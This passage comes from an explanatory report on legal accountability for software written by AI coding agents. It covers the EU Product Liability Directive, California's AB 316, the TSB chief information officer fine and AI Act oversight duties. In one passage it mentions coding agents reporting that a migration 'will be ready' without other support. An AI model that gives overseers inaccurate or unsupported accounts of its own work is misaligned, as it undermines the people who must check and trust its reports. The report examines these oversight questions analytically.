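She can also give the same model the clinic engineer's request again, say 100 times, whereas an air-crash investigator cannot have an aircraft's designers repeat their work under the same conditions. If 90 of the resulting services read the whole appointments table, the model probably tends to make that choice, and the firm should look for it in everything else the model has written. If only two do, something in the original session may have prompted the choice, and she should go back to the transcript. The experiment works only if the firm kept the request and the code as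 it stood that day, and if the vendor still offers that version of the model.

The remedies for mistakes by people and agents also differ. Haddon-Cave's criticism of ten people may have made others in their posts more careful. There is no reason to expect criticism of an agent to have that effect, so a finding about an agent's mistake should lead to a tighter limit or a new test, and name the manager who has to put it in place.

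## What the law expects of organisations and individuals

Once investigators know what happened, lawyers ask who must pay for the harm, whether anyone should be punished, and whether anyone had a legal duty to understand the system. Different laws govern each question. A firm may have to pay for harm that was nobody's fault, or may owe nothing even though nobody there understood the system it sold. The rules below are current as of early December 2026.

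### Who pays in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anybody was careless. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this covers cloud services as well as installed programs. The directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the older rules cover earlier ones.

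Suppose the clinic firm also sells an app, written by an AI agent, that tells patients how much of a blood-thinning drug to take. A patient follows its advice, takes too much and has a serious bleed. Nobody at the firm can explain how the app calculated her dose. The app is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The firm's inability to explain the dose doesn't by itself make the app defective, but it will make the patient's claim harder to defend against.

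The patient can't see the code, but if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results and complaints. The court can also require the firm to present that evidence in a way that is easy to understand, if the effort is proportionate. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that in Germany, disclosure includes documents the firm must create by compiling information it already has. German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and from software and service providers, which could include the vendor of the agent. An independent expert can examine source code without the other side seeing it, at least at first.

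A court will presume that the app is defective in any of these situations:

- The firm fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
- Even after disclosure, she faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, for example because the software is so complex, and she shows that a defect is likely.

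In the last situation the court can also presume that the defect caused her injury. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the app gave the right dose for the details she entered. It might do this with good tests, but the firm will struggle if nobody can say which medical rule the app was supposed to follow.

The directive creates no presumption of a defect merely because code went unread. A missing review matters under the second presumption only if a mandatory safety rule required one. Voss goes further than the directive in *The Code You Did Not Write*, claiming that a court may presume a defect if the producer can't show that it followed the required processes, so that failing to review code becomes evidence against the firm.

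The disclosure rules can give firms a reason to keep fewer records, because a firm can disclose only what it has. A firm that deletes the records of its agents' sessions every night has less to hand over than one that keeps them. But it also has less evidence to rebut a presumption, and a judge may wonder why it deleted them.

### Harm the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. The clinics that couldn't open their diaries therefore get nothing under the directive. The shops that the payments company charged the wrong fees also get nothing, because they lost only money. Both have to rely on their contracts or on ordinary national law.

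This is a large gap, because much of the harm that business software does is financial. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the same gap exists for AI agents, since a company that sells one under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money it loses. In late October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers disagree about whether to revive separate rules on AI liability.

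Where the directive does apply, a firm can't use its contract to escape liability to the injured person. If the firm compensates that person, it can try to recover the money from any other business that is liable. The vendor of a coding agent may not be liable, because the agent wrote the product but isn't a component of it.

### How far national law had got

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no publicly known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) doesn't count Lithuania as finished, but Reed Smith gives the number of the Lithuanian act, so at least four states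 (those three and Germany) were probably ready. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim damages from the state. For a while, the same injury from the same app could therefore lead to different results in Austria and Germany.

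The directive also lets national laws differ. It gives a firm a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but states may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier tests for the presumption about complex products, though Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows that.

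Great Britain still applies its 1987 law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products, but it doesn't expect to issue its final report until late 2027. The Windsor Framework requires Northern Ireland to follow the EU directive, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there as of September.

### What California's AB 316 prevents

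In October 2025 California's governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316. Under this law, a defendant in a civil suit who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 removes a defence, but it doesn't make anyone strictly liable. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must still show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, the defendant can still offer evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the bar on this defence "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

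A firm might offer several excuses for software that an agent wrote:

| Excuse | EU directive | Negligence claim in California |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did it by itself | No defence | AB 316 bars it |
| Nobody here understood the code | No defence | Allowed, but it may suggest carelessness |
| The fault arrived in a later update | No defence if the firm controlled the update | May help to show that the firm took care |
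| Nobody could have known | A defence only if the defect was undiscoverable by anyone, and not in every state | Allowed as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable |
| Another company was also at fault | The firm still owes the injured person the full amount | Allowed as evidence of that company's share |

In Europe, the injured person doesn't have to prove fault, so what the engineers knew matters mainly when the firm tries to rebut a presumption. In California, the argument may be about whether the engineers should have known more, which philosophers discuss as culpable ignorance.

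### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

Neither law punishes anyone for failing to understand a system, but British banking regulation comes closer. Since 2016 the Senior Managers regime has required banks to assign specified responsibilities to named senior people, as the Bank of England explains. Each must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business complies with the regulator's rules.

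The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) shows what this meant for Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had been using computer systems owned by Lloyds, its former parent. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's system. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run it with the help of 85 other suppliers. Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS and had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company.

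TSB moved most of its services over a weekend in April 2018, and reversing the move was practically impossible. The customer data arrived safely, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. The disruption affected about 1.9 million customers and took TSB at least eight months to resolve.

Two weeks before the move, SABIS had written to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were then unfinished. Three of the four suppliers that SABIS considered critical had confirmed they were ready, and the fourth did so five days later, but all except one of these confirmations listed work still to do. The regulator described the confirmations as partly statements of good intention or expectation, not of completed work.

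Abarca then told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers didn't include the letter, although the memorandum recommending the move was 972 pages long.

The regulator didn't expect him to read the code or understand every server. It expected him to make sure that he or his team had checked four things:

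- whether SABIS and its suppliers had finished the outstanding work, with further formal assurance after the first letter
- whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances or just passed them on
- whether SABIS had robust ways to test, monitor and control those suppliers
- whether SABIS could still do the job, given that services moved earlier, including the mobile app and cash machines, had run into trouble

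The regulator wrote in the notice that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", so it wasn't enough that the suppliers had signed suitable contracts.

The regulator set the manager's fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his relevant annual income of about £777,000. It reduced this by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. The bank had already paid it £18.9 million. The regulator did not find that the manager had been dishonest or reckless. A manager can therefore be fined for relying too much on an assurance that he honestly believed.

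The duty is close to that of an intelligent customer at a nuclear plant. A chief information officer whose agents report that a migration "will be ready" by Friday has received much the same assurance as Abarca did in his letter. She should find out which tests have finished, and whether anything besides the agents' account supports the claim. The regime covers banks and many other financial firms, but it wouldn't apply to the head of engineering at a company that sells appointment software.

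### Who has a duty to understand

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty on particular people to understand a system. For high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They should also be aware that people tend to trust automatic results too much. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

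These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Italy already attaches criminal penalties to some of these duties. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, a professional user of a high-risk system commits a crime if it intentionally fails to set up the required human oversight and thereby endangers life or safety. Designers and producers can also be guilty through gross negligence. Prosecutors may find the offence hard to use until the AI Act's own duties apply.

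The AI Act regulates AI systems, however, and most programs that an agent writes aren't AI systems. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan must have someone competent to oversee it. But the Act probably doesn't require anyone to understand an ordinary program that an agent writes to record the repayments, even though a mistake in it could cost borrowers just as much.

Bank rules on model risk have a similar limit. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued joint guidance on the statistical and financial models that banks use to make estimates. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can spot a model's limits and get them corrected. These people need the competence to understand the model, a reason to look for faults, and enough influence to make others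 act on what they find. The guidance also covered models that banks bought, although a bank that couldn't see the code might have to rely more on testing how the outputs changed with the inputs. Regulators revise such guidance, so a bank should get the current wording from its supervisor.

A program that estimates how many borrowers will default is a model in this sense, but a ledger that adds up their payments isn't, because it doesn't estimate anything. The payments company could still apply the idea to its ledger, much as its examiner did with the refund form.

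The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask who understands a particular system, and a board committee could insist on an answer. But the accord creates no legal duties, and firms that only use the companies' agents aren't part of it.

Outside heavily regulated fields such as nuclear power and aviation, the law rarely requires anyone to understand an ordinary program. The payments company can appoint someone who fully understands its ledger, but none of the rules above requires it to.

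### Whether the engineer who signs is at risk

Seemann argues in *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (ploeh blog, March 2026) that individual engineers should worry about being blamed for unread code. When such code kills people or loses millions of euros, he expects people to look for a scapegoat. He predicts that the AI company will say it never intended its system to run unsupervised, and a manager will say the engineer was paid to handle the technical side. He warns that the search usually ends "at the leaves of the organisational tree", and that the engineer could even go to prison.

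His example is James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison for his part in the company's emissions fraud. Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy. He had helped to design software that recognised an official emissions test and behaved differently on the road, and he knew what it did and what it was for. His case shows that an employee can't excuse a fraud by saying that his employer wanted it, but it is little guide to how the law treats an engineer who honestly misses a fault. It also doesn't fit the claim about leaves very well, since an American court sentenced the Volkswagen manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years, compared with Liang's 40 months.

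The employer usually pays for ordinary mistakes. English and American courts hold employers liable for their staff's negligence at work. The engineer who made the mistake may be liable too, but a claimant has little reason to pursue her when the company has more money and probably insurance. The company could in theory recover the money from her, but California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. German labour courts normally excuse slight negligence completely and divide the cost of ordinary negligence between employer and employee, but an employee who was grossly negligent may have to pay much or all of the cost.

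The EU directive is aimed at businesses, so an engineer who writes software for her employer isn't normally its manufacturer. Someone who works alone is in a different position. Januschewsky, who works in communications, builds his own tools with a coding agent and planned to start testing an email app with other users in mid-December. Anyone who sells software this way may be its engineer, its manufacturer and the defendant if someone sues, and may have their own savings at risk unless they sell it through a company.

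An engineer is at greater risk under criminal law if she signs that she reviewed a safety check when she knows she didn't, because that may turn a mistake into a false statement. If someone dies, some countries can also prosecute gross negligence, even if nobody lied. The developer who approved two hundred changes in a day is unlikely to go to prison for missing one, but she would be much safer if the log recorded that nobody had read them.

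Seemann's argument is stronger on blame inside the company. An employer can dismiss someone on far weaker evidence than a court needs to convict her, as apparently happened to the developer in India. His claim that a manager can plead ignorance of technical matters is doubtful, at least in a British bank, because the regulator fined an executive, Abarca, for what he failed to ask. But few software firms have a regulator with that power.

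### Understanding or insurance

A firm that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but prevention may cost more than insurance. Suppose a program has a 2% chance each year of a serious failure that would cost other people £5 million. The firm would have to pay only £1 million of that, for injury, because its contracts exclude the rest. Giving an engineer the time to understand the program properly would cost the firm £30,000 a year and halve the chance of failure.

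This would prevent £50,000 of expected harm a year (1% of £5 million), so it is well worth doing. But it would save the firm only £10,000 in expected claims (1% of £1 million), so the firm probably won't pay the engineer unless it fears losing customers. With fixed-price insurance, it wouldn't save even that. An insurer that recognised the engineer's value could reduce the premium by £10,000, but that still wouldn't cover her time. The main obstacle here is that the firm doesn't have to pay for most of the harm. If it were liable for all £5 million, an insurer that priced the risk accurately could make understanding worthwhile for the firm.

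Advice to firms focuses on records and insurance. Reed Smith tells companies to map where they are exposed, find out how quickly they can collect and explain their evidence, review their contracts, audit their updates, and check their insurance. This is sensible advice, and following it may reveal that nobody at a firm can explain its evidence. But a firm could follow all of it without making anyone responsible for understanding the code. German legislators also focused on insurance, asking the government in a non-binding resolution to consider making it compulsory for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers.

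Insurers may start to ask whether anyone can explain a program before they cover it. Under the Italian decree, a person harmed by an AI system can sue the liability insurer directly, within the limits of the policy. An insurer that expects to defend a program in court therefore has good reason to ask. Cyber insurers already ask about their customers' security controls, and they could ask a software firm how many of its critical modules have a named person who has passed a comprehension check. They would need to believe that such checks predict fewer claims, and there is little evidence for that so far.

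The directive is too new to show how firms will respond. The European Commission has to evaluate it by December 2030 and report on the costs and benefits and whether firms can get product liability insurance. The Commission doesn't have to examine whether firms understand their products any better.

Insurance offers less protection against a personal duty like Abarca's, since British regulators don't allow firms to insure against regulatory fines. The duty gives a senior manager a reason to ask what her suppliers have actually finished. But it also gives her a reason to collect documents that will look good later. TSB had many of these, including the 972-page memorandum and more than 40 reports from its consultants. The duty is more likely to produce understanding if the regulator, like the payments company's examiner, asks the manager before anything has gone wrong to explain why she believes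 the system is ready.
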